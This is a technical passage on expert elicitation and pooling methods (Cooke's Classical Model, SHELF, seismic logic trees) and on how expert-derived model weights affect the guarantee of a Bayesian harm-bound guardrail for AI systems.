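Suppose the interval for a joint's failure pressure runs from 5 to 17 bar. An expert whose quantiles are 8, 10 and 13 scores 0.54 on this question. A second expert, whose quantiles are 9.5, 10 and 10.75, has a range a quarter as wide and scores 1.74.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cutoff, and is zero otherwise:

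weight ∝ C × information if C ≥ cutoff, else 0

Suppose the second expert has the calibration score of 0.014 from the table, the first has 0.83, and each expert's information score is the same on the other questions as on this one. The products are 0.024 and 0.44, so without a cutoff the second expert gets 5% of the weight and the first gets 95%. The second expert's narrow ranges triple their weight but can't make up for poor calibration, and the method is designed to work this way. Within a study, information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores often differ by a factor of 10,000.

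The analyst chooses the cutoff by trying different values. Each value gives a different weighted average of the experts' distributions, which the analyst scores on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then picks the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke and Goossens say that, in the long run, this scheme gives experts no reason to misstate their beliefs. A variant lets an expert's weight differ between questions, so that experts count for less on questions where their own ranges are wide.

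The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. If most of them concern pipes in one town, and an unusually dry summer has weakened all the pipes, even a well-calibrated expert will miss on many questions at once. In the simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the usual score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of calibrated experts, when it should do so for 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A simple correction replaces the number of questions with this effective number. If the effective number for the ten questions in the table were five, the statistic would halve and the score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15.

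### From quantiles to a prior on a parameter

A prior must give a probability to every range of values, but an expert supplies only a few quantiles. The Classical Model spreads the probability between neighboring quantiles evenly, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. SHELF fits a standard curve, such as a normal or lognormal distribution, and shows the result to the experts for approval.

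Suppose the experts in a SHELF workshop agree that the failure pressure of a joint, θ, has a median of 10 bar and quartiles of 9 and 11. A normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.48 fits these numbers exactly, but so does a Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The probability that the joint fails below 6 bar is 0.35% on the normal curve and 2.8% on the Student-t curve. This eightfold difference comes only from the choice of curve. Under the Classical Model, an expert whose 5% quantile is 8 bar, with an interval that starts at 5, assigns a probability of 1.7% to failure below 6 bar and zero to failure below 5 bar. The start of the interval depends partly on other experts' answers. Guardrails are meant for rare failures, which fall in the part of the curve that the experts' answers determine least.

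The finished curve serves as the prior in Bayes' rule. If the joint has held at 6 bar, the likelihood is zero for θ below 6 and constant above it. The update therefore removes the part of the curve below 6 and leaves the shape of the rest as the experts drew it.

Some parameters are hard to ask experts about. An engineer knows what a failure pressure is, but Mikkola and colleagues point out that many parameters, especially in the social sciences, have no meaning outside their model. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes asking experts instead about things they could observe, such as the number of leaks in a year, and working out which priors on the parameters would imply their answers. These questions suit what experts know, but the method takes longer and the analyst has to tailor it to each model.

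Separate priors for several parameters are enough only if learning one parameter would tell the expert nothing about the others. Otherwise, the experts might be asked, for example, for the probability that two joints are both stronger than their medians or both weaker. O'Hagan considers methods based on standard joint distributions unreliable for more than four or five related quantities. He prefers to redefine the quantities so that they become independent. The 2014 workshop did this by asking experts for a percentage change in the illness rate, which the project could multiply by the current rate and the future population.

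### Agreement or measured performance

Cooke and O'Hagan disagree about what a combined distribution should represent. O'Hagan thinks a probability has to be somebody's belief, and a weighted average of several experts' distributions may not match what any person believes. The rational impartial observer is meant to be a hypothetical person who holds the combined belief. He also thinks that experts should hear one another's evidence, and that they are best placed to judge which arguments deserve more weight. Averaging their distributions leaves out this judgment, so if two experts rely on the same old survey, it is counted twice. In a discussion, somebody may notice the overlap.

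Cooke and Goossens do not aim for agreement, because experts who know different things should disagree when the uncertainty is large. They think interested parties should accept a method before seeing its results, and that the method should be checkable against facts. On this view, an expert's weight should depend on performance on the seed questions, not on colleagues' opinions, which are a poor substitute. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of their colleagues matched experience and publications but not performance. This raises a concern about SHELF, although rating a colleague's standing differs from weighing an argument one has just heard.

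The averaging rule matters too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) explains the two common ones. Linear pooling, which Cooke uses, takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to one. If the operator and the inspector count equally, their probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20 for the weak joint become 0.105 under linear pooling and 0.048 under logarithmic pooling. If the operator had given the weak joint zero probability, linear pooling would still give it 0.10, but logarithmic pooling would give it zero. Logarithmic pooling therefore lets any one expert rule out a hazard, which is a serious defect for a guarantee that fails when the true model has zero probability.

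Cooke's cutoff can have the same effect. In 15 of the 33 studies Colson and Cooke examined, the version with fixed weights gave all the weight to one expert. They say this was usually because adding anyone else would not have improved the combined score, rather than because the others had all done badly. If the inspector is the only one who believes in the weak joint, and her ranges on the seed questions were too narrow, her warning disappears from the prior. In a SHELF meeting she could at least argue her case, though the group might still talk her out of it. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final answers next to the combined one, which would let whoever sets up the guardrail see that someone had given a warning.

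## The calibration record of expert elicitation

The disagreement between Cooke and O'Hagan is partly about facts, and studies using the Classical Model provide data on it. Each study records its seed questions, the experts' ranges and the true values. Cooke and his colleagues have published these records and done much of the analysis, and their critics have used the same data.

### How well calibrated the experts are

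In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke scored 320 experts from 33 studies, most of which had ten seed questions. If all of them had been calibrated, about 16 would have had a calibration score below 0.05 by chance, but 233 did. More than half scored under 0.005, and about a third under 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts. According to the supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, 140 experts, or 26%, scored above 0.05.

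The experts were established specialists answering questions from their own fields. Most panels included at least one well-calibrated expert. About two-thirds of the 33 studies had at least two experts with calibration scores above 0.05, but about a fifth had no expert above that score. In the Great Lakes study, the nine experts' scores ranged from about one billionth to 0.45.

The calibration score doesn't directly measure how often an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value, because medians that are consistently too high or too low can also lower it. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values still scores 0.001 if every true value is below the expert's median. If the errors are evenly balanced, an expert has to miss six out of ten to score below 0.005.

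For some panels, however, the published figures imply a minimum number of misses. Calleo reports each expert's value of the statistic 2 × N × I(s, p) for three panels. On one, 15 experts answered 21 seed questions about political violence. For a given number of misses, the statistic is largest when all the misses are on one side and all the other true values are on one side of the median. With nine or fewer misses, it cannot exceed 44.4. Thirteen of the 15 experts had higher values, so each missed at least ten of the 21 true values, when a calibrated expert would miss about two. By the same reasoning, four of the six experts on a panel about oil and economic growth missed at least 11 out of 20. The figures for the third panel, on terrorism and conflict, are lower and imply less. Calleo chose these panels because their seed questions were related, so they are not a fair sample, but they show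 that a specialist's 90% ranges can contain the true value only about half the time or less.

### Performance weights against equal weights

If experts differ this much, it seems natural to give the better ones more weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies, scoring both by the product of calibration and information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 studies, and their score was typically 3.4 times as high.

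This test is circular because the same product, on the same questions, had already determined the weights and the cutoff. Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008 and tried a fairer test on 14 studies. He left out one seed question at a time, set the weights from the others and checked the prediction for the missing one. Performance weights did better in nine studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng repeated the exercise and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

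According to Colson and Cooke, Cooke's reply is that leaving out one question at a time biases the results against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining nine tosses, and the combination gives tails only 0.32. Whichever toss is left out, the combination gives its actual result a probability of 0.32, so over ten tosses the combination's likelihood is about a hundredth of what equal weights would give. The method is biased, but part of the loss would also occur in real prediction. Someone who had seen only those nine tosses would use the same lopsided weights for the next one, and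 would on average predict it slightly worse than with equal weights.

Later tests held back several questions at once. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke preferred to set the weights using 80% of the questions and test them on the other 20%. Cooke and colleagues did the same with the larger collection, which includes the earlier 33 studies.

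| Test | Studies | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions that set the weights | 33 | 32 |
| One question left out at a time (Clemen) | 14 | 9 |
| Every possible split (Eggstaff) | 62 | 45 |
| 20% of questions held back | 33 | 26 |
| 20% held back, larger collection | 49 | 42 |

Performance weights therefore do better more often than chance would explain. Their advantage shrank when Colson and Cooke held questions back, with the typical ratio of the products in the 33 studies falling from 3.4 to 1.4.

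The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average, although two or three held-back questions are too few to identify a bad forecaster. Performance weights made up for the difference with higher information scores, which were about double those of equal weights in the 33 studies. This roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. A narrower range helps someone who needs a precise forecast, but a harm bound fails when the truth gets too little weight, so the wider distribution may be safer for that purpose.

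### Whether ten questions can identify the best experts

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. For each study, they created 1,000 imaginary panels by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the panel's members. If only luck separated the experts, a real panel would look like its shuffled versions. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that noise might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

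Their conclusion that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights doesn't follow. Experts can differ in real and lasting ways even if ten questions are too few to tell which of them are better, and weights based on a poor measurement can do more harm than good.

Williams and colleagues report that Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions cannot establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two questions out of ten, which would look respectable.

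The Classical Model can be useful without detecting such small differences. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to detect that gap but not to rank the good experts reliably, and the weights depend on that ranking. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights from 13 questions at a time, in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues concluded that cross-validation supports the method "but not a specific PW [performance-weighted] combination".

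### Averaging ranges or distributions

How an analyst averages experts' answers can matter more than how the experts are weighted. Cooke and colleagues compared point predictions with the true values for 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted average of their whole distributions. The error was 1.65 times as large as with a performance-weighted average of the distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging distributions, and the performance weights had an added advantage because they were tested on the same questions used to set them.

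In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but both averages of their distributions had medians close to 200.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can be worse. If one expert gives a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another gives a range from 10 to 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original and overlaps neither. Colson and Cooke report that this averaging produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies and below 0.001 in nine.

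The IDEA protocol averages the experts' limits in this way. Its discussion round may reduce the damage by first bringing the answers closer together, as happened with the starfish estimates. But those were best guesses on one question, so they do not show how often IDEA's ranges contain the truth. An analyst who needs a prior could keep the discussion and then average the experts' whole distributions instead of their limits.

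### Dependent seed questions

Most of these comparisons use the calibration score, which underrates calibrated experts when the seed questions are related. In Calleo's simulations, the problem grew with the number of questions. At one moderate level of dependence, the share of calibrated experts scoring below 0.05 rose from 10% with ten questions to 62% with 100, because each related question adds less evidence than the score assumes. Among calibrated experts, those who know little score worst, because they anticipate none of a shock that affects every question, while better-informed experts anticipate part of it.

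Dependence between seed questions explains only some of the poor results in real studies. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies, and 75% had scores below 0.05. If the seed questions carried only as much information as two-thirds as many independent questions, the share would be 61%. If they carried only as much as half as many, it would be 52%, about ten times what chance would produce among calibrated experts. Correcting for dependence did not change the overall conclusion about the political violence panel. Halving the effective number of questions also shifted more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 44% of the studies and changed which expert ranked first in 9%.

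Cross-validation has the same weakness. If a dry summer affects both the questions that set the weights and the questions held back, an expert who happened to expect dry weather does well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. The splits behind the 42 wins out of 49 did not do this, so that result may somewhat overstate how well performance weights work.

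In the simulations, correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts, but dropping the cutoff did. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduced the forecast error on new questions by 13 to 19% without a cutoff, but by at most 6% when the cutoff was chosen to maximise the combined score. This is another reason to be wary of a cutoff that can remove a lone dissenter from the prior.

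### Performance weights against a group discussion

Williams and colleagues tried the Classical Model and SHELF on the same three specialists in motor neurone disease, who answered ten seed questions individually and then discussed them in a SHELF meeting. For each question, the Classical Model weighted the specialists by their answers to the other nine. The logarithmic score in the table depends on the probability density a distribution gives to the true value. The quadratic score combines this density with a penalty for concentrating probability in a narrow range.

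| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two measures that use the whole distribution, and the Classical Model had the most accurate medians. The design slightly favoured SHELF, because the experts were answering for the second time, had seen one another's answers and could ask the facilitators what a question meant. SHELF also produced narrower distributions, which could reflect either shared knowledge or shared overconfidence. With three experts and ten questions, the result is only suggestive.

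The experts' weights in the study also depended heavily on the choice of seed questions. Four of the ten asked for a number of cases per 100,000 people, and the other six asked for percentages. One expert gave very different answers from the others on the four, though the meeting brought their views closer together. The Classical Model gave this expert no weight, but without those four questions the expert would have had the largest weight, 0.45. This expert did best on the six percentage questions, which look more like the probabilities the clinical trial needed, such as the chance that a patient tests positive.

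Colson and Cooke accept that seed questions must closely resemble the questions of interest, and that reviewers who doubt the resemblance will reject the weights. A direct test would compare the experts' answers to the questions of interest with what later happens, but people usually turn to elicitation because nobody can observe those outcomes.

### Rare events

Nearly all of this evidence concerns quantities with known numerical answers and probabilities between 5% and 95%. A harm bound often depends on much smaller probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a chance below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases in which it never happens. Detecting a large error takes fewer cases. If an expert estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 but it is really 1 in 100, there is a 95% probability of seeing at least one event in 300 cases, compared with 26% if the estimate is correct.

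The 49 studies contain 580 seed questions. If their experts had given limits they judged to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded, and no true value had exceeded them, this would show only that the real chance was below about 1 in 200.

The errors visible in the database are a reason to be wary of experts' smaller probabilities. Suppose an expert's beliefs follow a normal curve with the right centre, but the 90% range contains the truth only half the time. If the truth also follows a normal curve, its spread is about 2.4 times what the expert thinks. The truth then has about a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a value that the expert gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. It falls outside the 90% range five times as often as the expert expects, but exceeds this more extreme value about 100 times as often. Other curves would give other numbers, and nobody can tell from ten seed questions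 which curve is right.

According to Colson and Cooke, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment in 1975, and found big differences between experts. In 1990 it published NUREG-1150, an assessment of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. The analysts broke accidents down into sequences of events rather than simply asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe. They convened expert panels only for quantities that data and models could not settle, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. They weighted the members of each panel equally.

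Breaking a rare event into steps gives experts easier questions. A chance of one in a million might become three steps with a chance of 1 in 100 each, which is closer to what engineers have experienced. But the errors multiply, so if the experts understate the probability of each step by a factor of three, they understate the result by a factor of 27. The error can be larger still if the calculation treats the steps as independent when they have a common cause, such as an earthquake that disables both the main pump and its backup.

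The final figure is hard to check against experience. If the chance of core damage is 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, as a study might estimate, five reactors have a 99% chance of running for 40 years without it. If the true chance is ten times higher, they still have a 90% chance. Those 200 reactor-years without core damage would therefore do little to show which figure is right.

Some components of a nuclear risk estimate are easier to check. In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Union used the Classical Model in joint studies of nuclear safety. The panel on how radioactive material spreads through the atmosphere had 23 seed questions, which are questions whose answers the analysts can check. Good scores on these questions would support the panel's estimates of where a release would go, but not an estimate of how often a release would happen.

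Experts may also have no predictive skill on some subjects. Colson and Cooke consider elicitation inappropriate where a field has no relevant measurements, and cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. If that view is right, it would be a serious limitation for a guardrail on an AI system that deals directly with people.

The weights in the water main example are easier to check. One main can't show whether the inspector's weight of 0.20 for the weak joint is well calibrated, because the joint is either weak or it isn't. But if the town dug up 30 similar mains, the inspector would expect to find about six weak joints, while the operator, who gave a weight of 0.01, would expect none or perhaps one. The results would probably show whose weight was closer for mains of that kind. Someone would still have to judge whether this main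 is of that kind.

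## Turning expert judgment into weights on whole models

The inspector can check the weight she gave to the weak joint by digging up 30 mains and looking at whether their joints are weak. Nobody can check rival theories of an epidemic or an economy by direct inspection. Seed questions don't settle which theory is true either, because their answers are numbers, such as the pressure at which a joint failed in a laboratory. They can show how well an expert judges quantities, but it is only a guess that the same expert will weigh theories well.

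Weights on models also require a list in which exactly one model is true, so the models must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The possible values of a quantity meet this requirement automatically, since a joint fails at one pressure somewhere on the scale. If the engineers' models mean "the wall is corroded" and "a joint is weak", both can be true of the same main. If they mean "only the wall is corroded" and "only a joint is weak", they exclude each other but leave out a main with both defects. Covering every combination of ten possible defects takes 1,024 models, and the list still includes only defects that somebody has thought of.

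The weights also depend on how many models are listed. Suppose the engineers replace the weak-joint model with 20 versions that differ in how often the alarm goes off. The inspector's weight of 0.20 is now split among them, an average of 0.01 each, so the prior weight on the true model typically falls about twentyfold, even though her opinion of the main hasn't changed.

### Logic trees in earthquake hazard studies

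The closest precedent is seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level. It combines a model of where and how often earthquakes occur with a ground-motion model, which predicts how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance. Seismologists have published rival models of each kind, and since the 1980s analysts have arranged them in logic trees. Each fork in the tree is a choice between models, and experts give every branch a weight. The weights at a fork add up to one, and multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of that combination of models. For example, a path with four branches weighted 0.3 each has a weight of 0.0081.

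In the 1980s, two major studies of the earthquake hazard to nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States relied on expert judgment and got significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other organisations later sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which recommended a procedure for such studies. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version, which has four levels of increasing complexity and cost.

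At Level 3, a team of experts first gathers all the data and models that might matter. Proponents of rival models then defend them at a workshop. The team must judge these models impartially, build a logic tree, and justify in writing its weights and its exclusion of any model. A peer review panel follows the work and must endorse it. The NRC contrasts this with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already have what they need to answer.

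The team aims to represent the full range of technically defensible interpretations. The NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a team has done so, and that nobody would need the study if such a test existed. Confidence in the weights therefore rests on the procedure and the panel's endorsement. A panel can tell whether the team considered a model and gave its reasons, but it cannot measure whether a weight of 0.3 should have been 0.03.

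Teams must also leave out any model they consider indefensible, instead of giving it a low weight to look comprehensive. The NRC's reasons include needless computation and unforeseen effects on the result. The rule makes sense for a guardrail that would otherwise block every action because of one far-fetched theory. But an excluded model can't gain weight as data arrive, as it could if it started with a weight of 0.001. The written reasons for each exclusion would therefore matter as much to a harm bound as the weights.

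### Whether branch weights are probabilities

The harm bound requires each model's weight to be the probability that the model is true. Seismologists disagree about whether the weights on their logic-tree branches are probabilities of this kind. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether the branches can be both mutually exclusive and exhaustive in practice. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that such objections matter only to someone who thinks a branch represents a model as "true".

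Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, illustrate the problem with two boys and five biased coins. Tim's coins land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and Tom's with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If a boy and then one of his coins are chosen at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown boy always tosses the same unknown coin, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. The earthquake hazard at a site is like the second case, because whichever model is correct stays correct from one earthquake to the next.

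Someone betting on a single toss should still use 54%. For the long-run hazard, Marzocchi and colleagues recommend treating the branches as a sample of reasonable models and using it to infer a distribution for the true hazard. The weights then no longer have a specific probabilistic meaning, which may suit a hazard map, but the harm bound needs that meaning. Other practitioners keep the probabilities by reading a weight as the chance that a model is "the one that should be used". This does not support the harm bound either, because the theorem that protects the true model's posterior applies only to a model that generates the data.

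### How the hazard estimates compare with observed shaking

*Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* (Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito, 2023) evaluates a 2004 Italian model, its 2019 successor and a 2020 European one. At L'Aquila, a high-hazard site, two of the models can differ by more than 35% for the same kind of shaking. For each model, the researchers simulated 500,000 histories of 50 years and counted how often shaking exceeded the mapped levels at 143 recording stations. They compared these counts with the stations' records from 1973 to 2019.

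The models failed eight of nine tests for shaking expected once in 50 years, always because strong shaking occurred less often than they predicted. Iervolino and colleagues suggest that gaps in the records or the way analysts separate main earthquakes from aftershocks could explain some of this. The models failed two of the 27 tests for rarer shaking. All three models got the same result in nine of the 12 comparisons. The stations recorded between zero and two exceedances of the rarest level, expected once in 2,475 years, and even zero was compatible with every model.

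Data this sparse can hardly correct the weights on models. Suppose one model expects two exceedances in the whole record, another expects three, and one occurs. If exceedances are independent, the odds shift towards the first model by a factor of only 1.8. The tests also used a single branch or a simplified version of each logic tree, so they provide little evidence about whether the experts weighted the branches well.

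Historical reports of damage go back much further. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compares these reports with seismic hazard maps for five countries or regions.

| Region | Map's return period (years) | Length of record (years) | Predicted share of sites exceeding the map | Observed share |
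|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 28.9% | 6.4% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66.0% | 27.0% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 65.6% | 34.0% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33.5% | 3.3% |

According to Salditch and colleagues, the maps seem far too pessimistic mostly because of the equations that convert predicted ground acceleration into the intensity scale used for historical reports. Correcting the equation for California reduced the gap between predicted and reported shaking there by 40 to 70%. An analyst who had used the uncorrected comparison to reweight the branches would have moved weight towards models that predict less shaking, partly because of an error in the conversion.

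American maps did better against records from 2000 to 2016. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps…*, found general agreement, although the maps overstated one kind of shaking in California. They also calculated that, for shaking expected once in 400 years, the true rate would have to be about three times the forecast for their test to have a 90% chance of detecting the error. Another 15 years of records would lower this to 2.2 times.

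Balanced rocks provide evidence over much longer periods. Caklais, Rood and colleagues (2020) used a fragile rock that had stood for about 21,000 years and removed the branches whose predictions were inconsistent with its survival. For shaking expected once in 10,000 years, this lowered the average estimate by about 30% and halved the range of estimates. Physical evidence can sometimes distinguish between models that experts had thought worth including. But Bayes' rule would only have lowered the weights of those branches, and a deleted branch can't regain weight if the researchers misjudged the rock's age or fragility.

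Some seismologists now use a "backbone" approach, which Bora (2024) describes as an alternative to "weights on models". Instead of weighting separate published models, the analyst takes one ground-motion model and scales its predictions up and down to cover the uncertainty. Douglas proposes weights for these scale factors where there are no local data and updates them where there are. Experts then judge a quantity rather than choose between theories, and they find that easier. The approach works when the rival models differ mainly in degree, but scaling can't capture a difference in kind, such as whether a pipe is sound or has a bad joint.

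### Asking about observable outcomes

Predictive elicitation, the indirect questioning about observable outcomes that Falconer and colleagues describe for parameters, can also produce weights on models. This works because the probability of an observation is the weighted average of what the models predict:

P(observation) = Σᵢ P(i) × P(observation | i)

Each answer gives one equation, and the weights must add up to one, so two suitable answers are enough for three models. Suppose the inspector, before seeing the records, gives a 62% chance of a month without leaks at ordinary pressure and an 8.65% chance of a burst on a night at high pressure. The sound and weak-joint models give a leak-free month a probability of 0.8, and the corroded model gives it 0.2. Therefore

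0.62 = 0.8 − 0.6 × P(corroded)

and the corroded model has a weight of 0.30. The equation for a burst then gives the weak joint 0.20, which leaves 0.50 for the sound pipe. These are the weights the inspector stated directly at the start.

The method can expose a missing model. If the inspector had put the chance of a leak-free month at 85%, the weight of the corroded model would have been −0.08. No valid weights can produce her answer, because every model puts that chance at 80% or less. Either she made a mistake or she has in mind a pipe in better condition than any of the models describes. Asking her for the weights directly might not have revealed this.

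However, small differences in small probabilities can change the weights a lot. With the corroded model still at 0.30, a 1% chance of a burst implies a weight of 0.0083 for the weak joint, while a 0.7% chance implies 0.00075. Few people can tell 0.7% from 1%, but the difference changes the limit on the harm bound's chance of failure by a factor of 11.

The questions must also concern something on which the models disagree. An analyst could ask the inspector how many of 30 similar mains would have a weak joint. This is better than asking for the chance of a burst at high pressure, which also differs between the sound pipe and the weak joint but is the probability the guardrail is supposed to calculate. The analyst can also offer a bet. If the inspector would rather win £4 if the joint proves weak and lose £1 if it doesn't than take the opposite side, she gives the weak joint a probability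 of at least 0.2. The town could settle this bet by digging up the joint, but this method wouldn't work for theories of the economy, because nobody can settle a bet on which one is true.

### Eliciting the structure of a model

Experts can weight models that someone else wrote, but they can also help build models, often as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each effect, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. The analyst asks the experts which variables directly affect which, then asks for the probabilities in the tables. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities.

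Experts may disagree about the arrows, and each possible diagram is a different model. If they agree on the order of ten variables from causes to effects, there are still 45 possible arrows and about 35 trillion possible diagrams, so nobody can weight the diagrams one at a time. The experts could instead give each arrow a probability, and the analyst could multiply these to get each diagram's weight. If the experts are 90% sure about each arrow and right about all 45, the correct diagram gets a weight of 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.0087. If they are wrong about three arrows, its weight is 729 times smaller, about 0.000012, and a plausible set with α = 0.0001 has no guarantee.

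An unnecessary arrow does less damage than a missing one. If a cause has no influence, the table can give the same probabilities whatever value that cause takes, but without an arrow the table can't represent an influence that is real. This favours including an arrow when in doubt, though this makes the tables larger and requires more questions for the experts.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reports many of these difficulties. There is no consensus on which kind of diagram, such as a Bayesian network or a fault tree, suits a given AI risk. A standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other, unless the analyst extends it. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good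 at one step of an attack is probably good at others. When the data are poor, adding detail can also make a model seem more accurate than it is.

Jackson and colleagues favour maintaining several models and comparing their results. Weather forecasters, for instance, weight models by the accuracy of their past predictions. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would again depend heavily on judgment. Jackson and colleagues note that models can give different estimates of a risk but still show that the same precaution would reduce it most. This is useful for choosing precautions, but a guardrail has to compare the risk itself with a threshold.

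### What pooling does to the harm bound

When several experts have given weights to the same list of models, the way an analyst combines them affects the guarantee directly. Let Pₑ(i*) be the weight that expert e gives to the true model. With m experts, the equal-weight average is

P(i*) = (1/m) × Σₑ Pₑ(i*) ≥ (1/m) × maxₑ Pₑ(i*)

The inequality holds because the other experts' weights can't be negative. The average therefore keeps at least 1/m of the prior mass that the best expert gave the truth. The limit on the chance of losing the true model is α / P(i*), so

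limit with the pooled prior ≤ m × limit with the best expert's prior

Suppose α = 0.0001 and the best expert gave the true model a probability of 0.01. The limit is then 1% for that expert alone and at most 10% for an equally weighted panel of ten, even if the other nine gave the true model zero. Equal weighting is attractive for a harm bound because nobody has to know which expert is best. With the ratio test, which needs no estimate of P(i*), the pooled prior delays the point at which a wrong model is certain to drop out by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

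Bayes' rule also adjusts the experts' shares as data arrive. The posterior from the pooled prior is an average of the experts' own posteriors, weighted by each expert's original share times the probability that expert's prior gave the data. An expert whose models predict badly loses influence but keeps some, unless that expert's prior made the data impossible. The operator's and inspector's priors gave the leak-free month probabilities of 0.626 and 0.62, so the records barely change their shares.

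Unequal weights give a weaker floor. If an expert has 5% of the total weight, the pooled prior gives the true model at least a twentieth of the mass she gave it, but Cooke's cutoff can remove her and reduce this minimum to zero. An analyst who wants to reward performance could distribute 90% of the weight by score and 10% equally. Each member of a panel of ten would then have at least 1% of the weight, so the limit could be at most 100 times the best expert's limit.

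A geometric average provides no floor, because a single zero makes the average zero. Very small weights can also pull it close to zero. Suppose one expert gives the weak joint a weight of 0.20, nine give it one in a million, and all ten put their remaining weight on a sound pipe. The equal-weight average for the weak joint is about 0.02, while the geometric average is about 0.0000035. A weight agreed in discussion has no floor either, because the group can persuade the lone dissenter to accept any number.

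The floor protects mistaken warnings as well as correct ones. If each of ten experts gives a different far-fetched theory a weight of 0.05, all ten theories have at least 0.005 in the average, and a guardrail with a small α will use every one. The floor also helps only if at least one expert gives the true model some weight. If all ten learned from the same textbook and it omits the true model, they all give that model zero weight, and its average is zero too. It therefore makes sense to recruit people who disagree about how the system works, even if some have poor calibration scores.

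### A reserve for unlisted models

Experts who doubt that their list is complete can reserve some weight for "none of these". Suppose a panel gives the sound pipe 0.60, the corroded pipe 0.30, the weak joint 0.08 and the reserve 0.02. The weights add up to one without anyone claiming that the three models are exhaustive. But the reserve is not a model, and it doesn't provide the predictions of data and harm that the guardrail needs.

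A cautious analyst might treat the reserve as certain harm. The average probability of harm is then at least 2% for every action, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks them all, including leaving the pressure alone. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible model is stricter still, because for any α below 0.02 the plausible set includes the reserve, which puts the risk of every action at 100%.

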